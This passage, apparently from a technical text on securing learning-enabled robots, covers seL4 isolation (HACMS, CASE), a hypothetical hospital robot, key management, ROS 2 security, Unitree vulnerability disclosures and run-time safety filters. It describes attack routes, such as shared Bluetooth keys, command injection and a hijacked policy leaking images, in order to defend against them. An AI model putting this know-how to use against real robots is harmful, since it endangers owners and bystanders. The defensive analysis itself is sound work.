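Correct code also does not help if someone configures it wrongly. Klein and colleagues note that even a system as small as the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability can open a path that the designers thought they had closed. They therefore use a tool called CAmkES to generate the settings from a diagram of the components and their connections. The tool also produces a proof that the settings allow only connections shown in the diagram. The designers must still judge whether the diagram itself is sensible.

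### The quadcopter's mission computer

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) applied these ideas to a small quadcopter. A flight computer read the sensors and drove the motors, while a mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. An internal network of a kind common in cars, a CAN bus, joined the two. Klein and colleagues name four properties that the mission computer had to guarantee:

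1. Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
2. The encryption keys do not leak.
3. The flight computer receives no other messages from the mission computer.
4. Untrusted software, such as the camera's, cannot influence the flight.

They assumed that an attacker might already control the camera, its drivers, the older software and every outside link, but that nobody could guess the keys.

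The camera and Wi-Fi software needed Linux, which is far too large to prove correct. The team put all of it in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer so that an operating system can run inside a compartment. Commands took a separate route:

1. A radio driver receives encrypted data from the ground station.
2. A small cryptographic component decrypts the data, checks that it comes from the ground station and discards anything that fails the check.
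3. A CAN driver passes the command to the flight computer.

The virtual machine's only connection to the rest of the software was to the cryptographic component, and it carried image data for the ground station. An attacker who controlled Linux could send false images over this connection but had no channel to the CAN driver. The attacker couldn't read the keys, because the connection carried messages and gave no access to memory. A hijacked radio driver could lose or scramble data, but it could not produce a valid command without the key.

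An inspector can therefore ignore millions of lines of Linux when judging the four properties. The claim depends on the isolation and the cryptographic component. The CAN driver also needs care because it comes after the check and could send its own commands, so Klein and colleagues draw it among the trusted parts.

The drawback is that one component now has both the keys and access to the flight computer, while it receives data from the radio and from Linux. An attacker who can exploit a bug in it with a malformed message gains both. The component therefore still needs close examination, which the design makes practical.

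### The rebuilt quadcopter under attack

HACMS began by giving a red team six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system so that its makers can fix the weaknesses. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves.

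The researchers replaced most of the software. They wrote the flight control and communication code in Ivory, a language that rules out many common memory errors, and added authentication and a detector for floods of messages. After 16 months the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It had lost some abilities on the way, with about 80% of its satellite navigation between waypoints working again. The researchers proved three properties of the whole system:

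- It is memory safe, so attacks that depend on reading or writing outside the proper area of memory fail.
- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
- Any well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually take effect at the motor controller.

The red team had another six weeks, again with all the documents and source code, and could not break in.

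The original system was easy to attack. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, call its defeat trivial, since among other weaknesses it used unencrypted communications that an attacker could hijack. Authentication alone would have stopped some of those attacks, so the before-and-after comparison, though striking, cannot show how much the proofs added. Because the third property includes the word "eventually", a stop command that takes effect two seconds late still satisfies it. A robot that works among people therefore needs a proved deadline.

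We also learn little about isolation from this first trial, because seL4 and the separate mission computer were added only in the programme's second phase. From then on, the red team could start with administrator rights inside the camera's compartment, on both the quadcopter and a full-sized helicopter that Boeing had converted, but it never got out of that compartment.

In August 2021 DARPA let anyone at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, try the same attack. Air Force Magazine reported that a video first showed it working on a conventional design, where hackers used an unpatched flaw in the camera software, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the quadcopter back to their own base. On the HACMS version, visitors could do anything to the camera software, including crash its virtual machine, which the ground station could restart remotely. None of them gained control of the quadcopter.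 Safety rules required DARPA to disable its ability to fly, so the trial tested only its computers. A few days at a convention are also weaker evidence than six weeks with the source code, though the visitors did attack the barrier between the camera software and the rest of the system.

Attackers now have AI tools that find flaws, so a red team's failure to break into a system in 2017 or 2021 is weaker evidence of security today than it was then. A proof does not weaken in this way, but better tools will also uncover its false assumptions, as the July 2026 flaws illustrate.

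The HACMS threat model assumed correct hardware and attackers without physical access, because remote attacks can hit many vehicles at once. Hospital visitors can touch the illustrative delivery robot, so its makers also have to protect its ports and casing. The tests excluded jamming because nobody can keep an attacker off the radio spectrum. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues could only require the aircraft to carry out a planned response when it lost the link. None of the proofs concerned learned behaviour. Conventional code flew the quadcopter, and its vision program looked for objects of a given colour.

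### Where the learned policy belongs

A learned policy belongs among the parts that are allowed to fail, which is where HACMS put the camera software. Nobody can verify its weights line by line, and it usually depends on Linux, large libraries and a graphics processor's drivers.

DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), produced a closer model for it. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, start from a surveillance drone with an existing mission planner, a large program that turns a task into a flight plan. Their analysis tools identified the planner and the ground station as the main sources of attack. The engineers moved the planner into a virtual machine on seL4 without changing its code, and then put new components around it:

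- Filters on its inputs and output pass only well-formed messages.
- One monitor raises an alarm if a flight plan enters a forbidden zone, and another if the planner stops responding.
- A gate admits messages only from ground stations whose software has passed a remote check for tampering.

The planner proposes a route, and other software decides whether the aircraft receives it. A learned policy can work under the same arrangement. For the illustrative hospital robot, the makers could assign authority like this:

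| Component | Receives | May send | Trusted for requirements 1 and 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, with Linux and the camera | Images, jobs, copies of distance readings | A proposed speed and direction, to the command checker | No |
| Wi-Fi driver | Network traffic | Encrypted data, to the cryptographic component | No |
| Cryptographic component | Encrypted data | Authenticated jobs, to the policy | No |
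| Laser and wheel-sensor drivers | Readings from their own devices | Distances and speed, to the checker and the policy | Yes |
| Command checker | Proposed movements, distances, speed | Movement commands, to the motor controller | Yes |
| Motor controller | Movement commands | Currents, to the motors and brakes | Yes |

The policy does not have permission to write to its own stored weights, the motor controller, the speed limits or the checker's map of doorways. The checker measures distances with the laser because the camera's driver shares a compartment with the policy, and an attacker who controlled that compartment could remove the patient from the camera's image.

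Under this arrangement, an attacker who hijacks the policy can still make the robot take medicines to the wrong ward or stop it from moving. The attacker can also try to extract camera images, perhaps hidden in ordinary status messages, so the makers need a separate check on outgoing data to keep patient information inside the hospital. Isolation guarantees that every movement the policy proposes passes through the checker, but the policy can still propose dangerous movements, and a checker with poor rules will let them through.

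Processor time needs the same protection as memory, because a policy that used all of it could stop the checker from running. CASE gives each component a fixed slot in a repeating schedule, and seL4 enforces the schedule. Suppose the illustrative robot's checker must run 50 times a second and needs at most 2 milliseconds each time. The schedule reserves 2 of every 20 milliseconds for the checker, and the policy cannot use that time, whatever it does.

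A large vision-language-action model makes this harder, since it needs several processor cores and a graphics processor that writes to memory directly. The makers could avoid most of the difficulty by giving the policy its own computer and letting it send only one type of message over a cable to a small, single-core safety computer. The quadcopter already separated its mission and flight computers in this way. A second computer costs money and uses battery charge, but it is easier to defend than a verified kernel on hardware that its proofs do not cover.

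### From demonstrations to working vehicles

CASE also tested whether product engineers with no experience of formal proof could use its method. A group of them at Collins Aerospace used the tools to connect pilots' and soldiers' wireless tablets to the electronics of a CH-47F transport helicopter, in a ground laboratory. They placed a gateway between the tablets and the existing network, with filters and monitors running on seL4. They finished on time and within budget, although they had underestimated how much processing the monitors needed and had to optimise them. Nobody had updated the seL4 proofs for that hardware, so the demonstration is better evidence that the tools are usable than that the system was proved secure. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that Proofcraft, a verification company, has since extended the proofs for 64-bit Arm processors to cover confidentiality.

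The current programme is Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS). According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, its tools should guide engineers towards software that is easy to prove correct and reduce the work of repairing proofs when the software changes. The second aim is probably more important for robots because they receive frequent updates.

*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports a first result, in which Collins ran RapidEdge unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. RapidEdge lets several drones plan and fly a mission together. In a simulation that included the real computer, it flew a surveillance mission as expected. RapidEdge normally uses several cores, but seL4's support for them was unfinished, so two of RapidEdge's applications had to run on the simulator instead.

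Cofer counts the single interface to the outside as a security benefit, and it does give attackers fewer ways in. But the mission planning, the collision avoidance and the link to the autopilot were all in the same virtual machine, so an attacker who got in could reach all of them. Klein and colleagues say that running a system in one virtual machine adds no security by itself and only prepares for dividing the system up. Collins plans to add firewalls, a behaviour monitor and a separate compartment for new functions, which would provide the protection the first version lacks.

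By September 2026 the work had spread to ground robots. At that month's seL4 Summit, according to seL4's *Summit 2026 Abstracts*, Trusted Science and Technology described early versions of ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, on seL4 for army vehicles. One option keeps a reduced Linux underneath, and another removes Linux. DornerWorks announced a demonstration on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University reported that AI agents can now draft system models, component code and tests for seL4 under the PROVERS tools, with people reviewing the drafts at set points. Using AI agents suits the method because a proof checker can reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, though people still have to judge whether the agent proved the right property.

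### How isolation fails in practice

Physical compartments did not protect cars from attack, because the connections between them allowed almost anything. Fisher and colleagues recount that in 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found that a car's internal networks were all connected, so any of its computers could reach any other. From the diagnostic port, they could replace the software on every computer. A year later they managed it without touching the car, in one case with a song that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player.

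A robot maker can repeat this mistake by allowing one convenient but overly broad message. If the illustrative robot's maintenance program may send "set any parameter to any value" to the command checker, an attacker who hijacks that program can raise the speed limit. A narrower interface, with a message that can only start a brake test, is much safer. But every extra compartment adds messages, delay and engineering work, and Klein and colleagues advise designers to stop dividing the software when the gain no longer justifies these additions.

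Shared drivers undermine isolation less visibly. Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and the seL4 proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly. A faulty driver could make a network card write its next packet over the kernel's memory. Designers can restrict each device to its own area of memory with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), if the chip has one and they configure it correctly. Even then, a fault in a driver that serves two compartments can affect both. If the laser that detects patients shares a network driver with the camera, a flood of images may delay the laser's distance readings.

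Writing a separate driver is less work than it may seem. Heiser cites a network controller driver that a second-year student wrote for an seL4-based system in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 lines for its Linux counterpart. If a maker must reuse a Linux driver, Heiser recommends running it in its own virtual machine and never using it for a safety-critical device.

The third kind of failure happens when a trusted component accepts data from an untrusted one without checking it. Parsers, the programs that convert incoming data to an internal form, account for a significant share of successful attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The CASE tools therefore generate filters from a formal description of valid messages and prove that each compiled filter matches that description. After each design change, they also check that the filter is still in place and that no path bypasses it, which would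 catch a direct connection that an engineer added to save time.

A filter of this kind checks only form, so it can accept the message "no person within 4 metres" while a patient stands in front of the robot. To catch the error, the checker needs a second source that the sender cannot influence, such as the laser. Commands pose the same problem. The cryptographic component accepts any order that carries the right key, and Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash. They see no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over that user's identity.

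## Securing the robot's links, updates and keys

Isolation and filters do not stop someone who holds a valid key, so the makers of the example hospital robot have to decide who holds each key, what it gives access to and how to revoke it. They have to do this whether a learned policy or a conventional program controls the robot.

### Seven measures and their costs

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
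|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each device | A key taken from one robot opens all the others. | The maker has to manage thousands of keys, and a technician who replaces a main board has to register the new one. |
| Authenticated commands | Outsiders forge, alter or replay orders. | The delay is tiny, but a lost key or a wrong clock stops the robot from accepting work. |
| Signed software and model files | Someone installs an altered update or swaps the policy. | The maker has to guard the signing key, and the hospital cannot install a quick fix of its own. |
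| Secure start-up | An attacker's changes survive a restart. | Starting takes longer, and the robot needs a spare copy of its software in case an update fails. |
| Least privilege | One stolen account or hijacked program reaches everything. | Engineers have to list every permission and revise the list when the software changes. |
| Logging | Intrusions go unnoticed or unexplained. | Logs need storage and may contain private data. |
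| Revocation | Former staff, stolen robots and leaked keys keep their access. | Every robot has to receive the cancellations, including robots that were switched off. |

If every robot contains the same key, someone who extracts it from one machine has it for all of them, even if the key is 128 bits long and too hard to guess. Xakep's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026) reports that the security researcher Andreas Makris found the same administrator password on every robot lawnmower made by Yarbo. Makris estimated that the flaws affected more than 11,000 machines. If an owner changed the password, an update could change it back. A remote operator could also release a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop. On the illustrative hospital robot, only a person standing next to it should be able to release the emergency stop.

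Giving each robot its own key adds little security if that key also gives access to other robots. Shark's robot vacuums each had their own certificate, a signed file that ties a key to one device. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the certificates' permissions were so broad that one taken from a single vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed this on its servers by 20 July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

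To authenticate commands, the sender and the robot can share a secret key k. The sender numbers each message m with a counter n and attaches a tag

τ = MAC(k, n, m),

where MAC is a message authentication code, a function that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The robot computes the tag itself. It accepts the message only if the tags match and n is higher than in the last message it accepted, which rules out forgeries and replayed recordings. An attacker could still block a "forward" command and deliver it three seconds later. Each command therefore also needs an expiry time, and the sender and robot have to keep their clocks in step. With a limit of 200 milliseconds, the illustrative robot would travel at most 30 centimetres at top speed before an old command expired.

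At 50 commands a second, a 16-byte authentication tag on each command adds only 800 bytes a second. Encrypting camera images takes more computation, since uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes a second.

The connection to the learned policy needs the same protection. LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source software for training and running robot policies. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) reports that LeRobot accepted data over an unauthenticated link in pickle, a format that can contain instructions for the receiving computer to run. Anyone who could reach the link could run programs on the computer that hosted the policy. By 2 June 2026 the developers had written a fix but had not included it in a stable release. Authentication would block anyone without a key, and a data-only format would limit what someone with a stolen key could do.

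### Signed updates and secure start-up

A robot's maker signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an attacker who extracts it from a robot still cannot sign an update. Encrypting updates with a secret stored in the robots does not offer this protection. In February 2026, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) disclosed that update packages from Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged robots, depended on a hard-coded key.

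The robot also has to refuse older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine release with a known flaw. The fourth requirement for the illustrative robot is that it run only software the maker has released and the hospital has accepted, so the software needs a signature from each. To guard against an intruder with a stolen login to its systems, the maker can keep its signing key inside a dedicated device that requires two people to approve each release.

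Model files need signatures as much as programs do, because new weights can change everything the robot does. A policy with 2.7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 5.4 gigabytes. If the robot reads 500 megabytes a second, checking the file adds about 11 seconds to each start. The signature proves where the weights came from, but not whether someone poisoned the training data before the maker signed them.

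Secure start-up applies these checks in sequence. The manufacturer permanently fixes a small program in the chip. This program checks the next one before running it, and that one checks the one after it. If a check fails, the robot can start its spare copy instead of stopping and blocking a corridor. Secure start-up doesn't stop an attack on running software, but it prevents altered programs from running again after a restart.

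The robot has to send its logs to another machine promptly, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete local copies. At 50 entries a second and 100 bytes each, a complete record of the example robot's movement commands would be 432 megabytes a day. The makers could have the robot send only records of logins, updates and refused commands to the hospital's server and keep the rest on board for a few days.

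Revoking keys involves a trade-off between security and availability. A robot that has been in a cupboard for a month has no record of the keys the maker has cancelled since. Certificates that expire after 24 hours limit how long a robot can trust a cancelled key, but a server failure of more than a day would then stop the whole fleet from accepting jobs.

### How ROS 2 passes messages

Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) divides a robot's software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named topics. On the illustrative robot, the laser driver would publish distances on one topic, and the policy and the command checker would subscribe to it. Most ROS 2 robots send these messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard that several suppliers implement. When a node starts, it announces itself and its topics on the local network. DDS then matches publishers with subscribers,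 and they communicate without a central server.

Engineers can add a sensor without reconfiguring anything else, but unless they turn security on, an attacker can add a node just as easily. A laptop on the same network could read the camera topic or publish movement commands. Trend Micro's *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* found DDS systems from more than a hundred organisations exposed to the internet.

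DDS Security, an extension of the standard, gives each participant a certificate and can encrypt and authenticate messages. A permissions file lists the topics that a participant may publish or read, and a governance file sets the rules for the whole network. The SROS2 tools create the keys, certificates and files. If a node's security files are missing, the node does not start in ROS 2's "enforce" mode, but it starts without protection in permissive mode.

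Vumetric, a security company, lists two 2019 flaws that caused SROS2 0.8.1 to leak information about a robot's nodes. The default governance file caused one of them.

Security of this kind takes time to set up. *SROS2* (2022), which introduces the tools, argues that robot security will suffer if the tools are hard to use, so they can work out the permissions by observing a running robot. This saves work but can miss rare events. If nobody triggers the fire alarm while the tools are observing the illustrative robot, the resulting permissions may block the alarm message. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) measured how DDS Security affects latency and throughput and compared it with a virtual private network, which sends all the traffic through an encrypted tunnel. The effect depends on message size and processor speed, so a maker should repeat such measurements on the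 robot it intends to sell.

### Flaws in Secure ROS 2

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, tested whether the protection works once it is turned on. They wrote a formal model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate and ran it through a model checker, a program that searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. The search led them to four vulnerabilities in SROS2. An attacker could get around the access controls, for instance by subscribing to topics without permission or injecting messages.

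The ROS 2 developers adopted one of the remedies that Deng and colleagues had suggested. According to *Secure SROS2*, the project's own page, they added certificate revocation to Rolling, the development version of ROS 2, in July 2022 and planned to include it in the next stable release. Without revocation, a robot that a hospital has sold can keep its access until its certificate expires. Revocation does not stop a node from misusing a certificate that is still valid, so the change is not evidence that all four flaws are closed. A maker should be able to show how its version of ROS 2 handles each flaw.

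It also has to track the DDS software underneath. When researchers found flaws across several DDS products, Ubuntu's *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* gave different advice for each supplier. OpenDDS users needed version 3.18.1 or later, CoreDX users needed 5.9.1 or later, and RTI customers were to contact RTI's support staff. Attackers can also get in through the security tools themselves. Gong and colleagues list an SROS2 package with a hidden malicious function among the supply-chain risks.

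### The Unitree G1 in 2025

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examined the hardware, software and network traffic of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. Owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. Unitree had protected this link with the same key on every G1, H1 and R1, and the weakness also affected its Go2 and B2 robot dogs. The setup program ran with full administrator (root) rights and passed the Wi-Fi name and password to a command interpreter without checking them, so anyone nearby who knew the shared key could take over the robot. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that a hijacked robot could then infect others in range.

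Within the robot, DDS carried camera, microphone and laser data unencrypted. The video-streaming software did not verify the certificate of the server it connected to, and the main board had exposed debugging connectors. However, Unitree's servers rejected an anonymous login attempt by an AI agent running on the robot. The researchers chose not to try logging in with the robot's own certificate.

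*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the full report on which the audit draws, nevertheless rates the G1's security B+. The rating gives credit for encrypted configuration files, which the researchers could not fully decrypt, but an attacker who takes over the robot by Bluetooth doesn't need to decrypt them. The audit's comparison table also lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts the audit's own findings.

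The audit's evidence of surveillance is also weaker than its summary suggests. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent about 4.6 kilobytes of data on its battery, joints, software services and computer load to servers abroad without telling its operator. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found software that could stream sound and video but could not confirm that it sent any. They also report traffic of about 1.03 megabits a second to one server, roughly 8,000 times what the periodic reports would produce, and do not explain the difference. A search of decrypted traffic, like the one proposed for the illustrative hospital robot, would show whether the robot was sending sound or video.

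Unitree stopped answering the researchers after an initial exchange, according to Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*.

### The UniBLEed disclosure in 2026

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes two separate ways to gain root access to the computer that runs the motors, camera and speakers of Unitree's G1 EDU robot. Laflamme reproduced the flaws, which affected firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

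The first attack, listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2026-76639, requires access to the robot's network. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes three weaknesses in its entry, *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). A bridge forwarded messages to DDS without authenticating the sender, every program could read a file containing a fixed key, and the chatbot's upload function did not check where it stored a file. An attacker could put a program where a service with root rights would run it.

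To exploit CVE-2026-76640, an attacker had to start within Bluetooth range and have that particular robot's key. The G1 gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme as saying that this is safe in theory, but the servers decrypted the key for any logged-in customer without checking whether the customer owned the robot. The key gave access to the Wi-Fi settings, where INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) records two older kinds of error: a script that did not separate data from instructions, and a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for its input.

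Each flaw has a measure that would have removed it:

| Flaw | Design fault | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| One Bluetooth key for several models (2025) | Each robot contained the secret of all the others. | A separate key for each robot |
| Unchecked Wi-Fi details (2025 and 2026) | The setup software treated data as instructions. | A filter that admits only valid names and passwords |
| Servers that opened any robot's key (CVE-2026-76640) | The servers checked who was asking but not what they owned. | Least privilege for customer accounts |
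| Buffer overflow (CVE-2026-76640) | A program open to strangers handled memory unsafely. | A memory-safe language, such as the one used for the HACMS quadcopter |
| Open bridge to DDS (CVE-2026-76639) | Being on the network counted as permission. | Authenticated commands |
| Uploaded file that ran as root (CVE-2026-76639) | One program could write what another ran with full rights. | Least privilege for files, and signed scripts |

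Unitree added the ownership check to its servers between 1 July and 6 August 2026, before Laflamme published. The check stopped the Bluetooth attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that someone who already had a robot's key could still use it. To cancel those keys, Unitree would have to issue new ones.

It is less certain whether the robot's own software has been fixed. Xakep reported on 2 September that Unitree had prepared fixes for most of the flaws but had not announced which public versions contained them. According to a later account from Laflamme in Modern Robotics, firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it. Laflamme praised Unitree's handling of the report, a clear improvement on 2025.

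Fixing flaws one at a time has not removed the underlying faults from Unitree's products. In February 2026, Laflamme gained root access to the Go2 robot dog through unauthenticated DDS messages (*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*). In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* listed another critical flaw in the Go2, which let outside input run as a command.

Laflamme showed that one G1 robot could attack another, but tested this only with two robots in a room. An intruder with root access could also replace the robot's vision models or turn off its collision detection. This is the most serious consequence for a learning robot because it invalidates any test of the original policy.

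### How often attackers can work remotely

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON convention, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis covered 1,134 assessed records. According to Modern Robotics, attackers could exploit 897 of these flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware.

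Most of those records do not concern robots specifically. Of the 255 that do, attackers could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. These figures cover only what researchers have looked for and published, so they do not measure how often criminals attack robots. They do support the decision to give the illustrative robot's network more attention than academic papers on robot attacks would suggest.

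The analysis found confirmed evidence of a fix for only about half of the robot flaws (127 of 255), compared with 90% for AI software. A fix also has no effect until someone installs it, as TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* points out about a critical flaw in Universal Robots' factory arms. Even when the law requires a maker to supply updates, a hospital still needs to know which of its robots have them installed.

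### What an inspector should ask for

- **Keys:** a test on two robots of the same model showing that no secret extracted from one opens the other.
- **Commands:** recordings in which the robot refuses forged, replayed and delayed messages from a computer already on the hospital's network.
- **ROS 2:** the governance and permissions files, and a log of a node without a certificate failing to join.
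- **Updates and models:** a demonstration that the robot refuses altered, unsigned and outdated files, with a list of the people who can approve a release.
- **Start-up:** a test in which someone changes the stored software and the robot falls back to its spare copy.
- **Accounts:** a record of the maker's servers refusing a customer who asks for another customer's robot, key or data.
- **Logs:** a copy on the hospital's server that survives after an administrator deletes the one on the robot.
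- **Revocation:** the time between cancelling a technician's access and the last robot refusing it, with one robot switched off at the start.
- **Known flaws:** a list for the exact versions installed, with the date of each fix and the share of the fleet that has it.

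## Overruling the learned policy while the robot runs

Signatures prove that the example hospital robot is running the policy its makers released, and isolation makes every movement the policy proposes go through the command checker. The policy can still propose driving into a patient, so the checker needs rules for when to overrule it and what to do instead. Engineers call this checking and overruling run-time assurance.

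*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains the main methods. It calls the supervised part the primary controller, which may be a human pilot, an ordinary program or a neural network. The safety proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so makers can retrain a policy without repeating the proof for the checker. But Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra software costs money, can fail and gives attackers another target. They also say that run-time assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller itself.

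### Allowed states and safe states

A state is the set of numbers that engineers need to predict how the robot will move. In a straight corridor two are enough: the robot's speed v, and the distance d that it can still travel before it comes within half a metre of whatever is ahead. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at the moment. If engineers write each rule as a function φ_i that is negative when the robot breaks rule i, the constraint set is

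C_A = { x : φ_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i }.

For the illustrative robot, the only rule so far is d ≥ 0. Obeying it now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but no driver can keep it there. The safe set C_S leaves such states out. It is a part of C_A with the property that

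if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀,

under a controller that respects the limits of the motors and brakes. Worn brakes therefore shrink the safe set even though the constraint set stays the same.

At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the illustrative robot travels 0.3 metres before its brakes act and 1.125 metres while they slow it down, so it needs 1.425 metres to stop for a stationary linen trolley. Stopping takes 1.7 seconds, during which a patient walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 1.7 metres. At top speed, the robot is therefore in the safe set only if d is at least 1.425 metres for the trolley and 3.125 metres for the patient. With the half-metre margin, the patient must be at least 3.625 metres away.

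A formula works here because two numbers describe the motion. For an aircraft or a robot arm, computing the whole safe set in advance is often impractical. The checker can instead simulate the backup controller, the simple fallback that takes over from the policy. The current state is safe if the simulated path stays within C_A and ends in a backup set, a small group of states in which the machine can remain indefinitely. Standing still is usually such a state for a wheeled robot. The result depends more on noise and model errors as the simulated path gets longer.

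### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture connects the primary controller and the backup controller to a switch. In every control cycle:

1. The policy proposes a command, u_des.
2. The checker predicts the state x⁺ that the robot would reach one cycle later if it obeyed.
3. If x⁺ is in the safe set, the checker passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command, u_b.

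Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, write the rule as

u_act = u_des if x⁺ is in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

The safe set is defined so that the backup controller keeps any robot that is inside it there. The robot carries out the learned policy's commands only if they also keep it in the set. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as its sensors and the model of its motion are correct.

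If the example robot approaches a trolley at full speed, and we ignore brake delay, the switch does nothing until d is just above 1.125 metres. The robot then brakes as hard as it can, which may knock over the medicines on board. If the measured distance fluctuates by a few centimetres, the switch may also pass control back and forth between the learned policy and the backup controller many times a second. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out brakes and motors. A latched switch avoids it by leaving the backup controller in charge until a separate condition holds, for instance until the path has been clear for two seconds.

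### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter does not have to choose between two commands. It looks for the command closest to the policy's proposal that is still safe:

u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to a barrier constraint.

U contains the commands that the motors and brakes can carry out. To write the barrier constraint, engineers need a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. They then require that

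ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that they choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so h never becomes negative.

For the illustrative robot, let a be the strongest braking it can manage and u its acceleration. Ignoring the brake delay, it can stop in time whenever

h = d − v²/(2a)

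is at least zero. If the obstacle is standing still, d shrinks at the rate v, while v changes at the rate u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/a.

Putting this into the barrier constraint and solving for u gives, for any positive speed,

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second with d = 2 metres, a = 1 metre per second squared and α = 1 per second. Then h = 2 − 1.125 = 0.875 metres, and the bound on u is 0.875/1.5 − 1, or about −0.42 metres per second squared. If the policy's command would keep the speed constant, the filter makes the robot slow down at 0.42 metres per second squared. If the command would slow the robot at 0.6 metres per second squared, the filter doesn't change it.

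At a steady 1.5 metres per second, this filter starts to slow the robot when d falls to 2.625 metres, which is 1.5 metres earlier than the switch. With α = 3 it would start at d = 1.625 metres and brake more sharply. As long as h is at least zero, the bound is never below −a, so the filter never requires more braking than the robot can produce. Engineers have to show that every filter stays within the robot's limits. If two constraints conflict, or one requires more than the motors can deliver, no command satisfies them all and the robot needs a backup controller.

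The filter can also preserve the useful part of a movement. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a real robot arm had to handle a bag without spilling its contents. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled them. A switching filter prevented most of the lifting but allowed very little movement along the table. A learned barrier filter removed the unsafe part of each command, so the arm slid the bag along the table.

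Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and describe filters as the remedy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) says that filters chatter too, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off. The two accounts are compatible because the filter's command varies smoothly with the state, but a noisy sensor can make the estimated state jump. A maker should therefore test a filter with the noise of the real sensors.

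A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands and give the backup more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. If the policy steers left around a pillar and the backup controller steers right, the averaged command drives the robot straight into it.

### When the checker's numbers are wrong

The filter's guarantee applies to the distance, speed and braking strength used in its calculation. In each row below, the illustrative filter uses d = 2 metres, a speed of 1.5 metres per second, full-strength brakes and a stationary obstacle, so it allows the same acceleration of −0.42 metres per second squared.

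| Actual situation | Actual h | What the robot needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as the filter assumes. | 0.875 m | Slow down at 0.42 m/s² or more |
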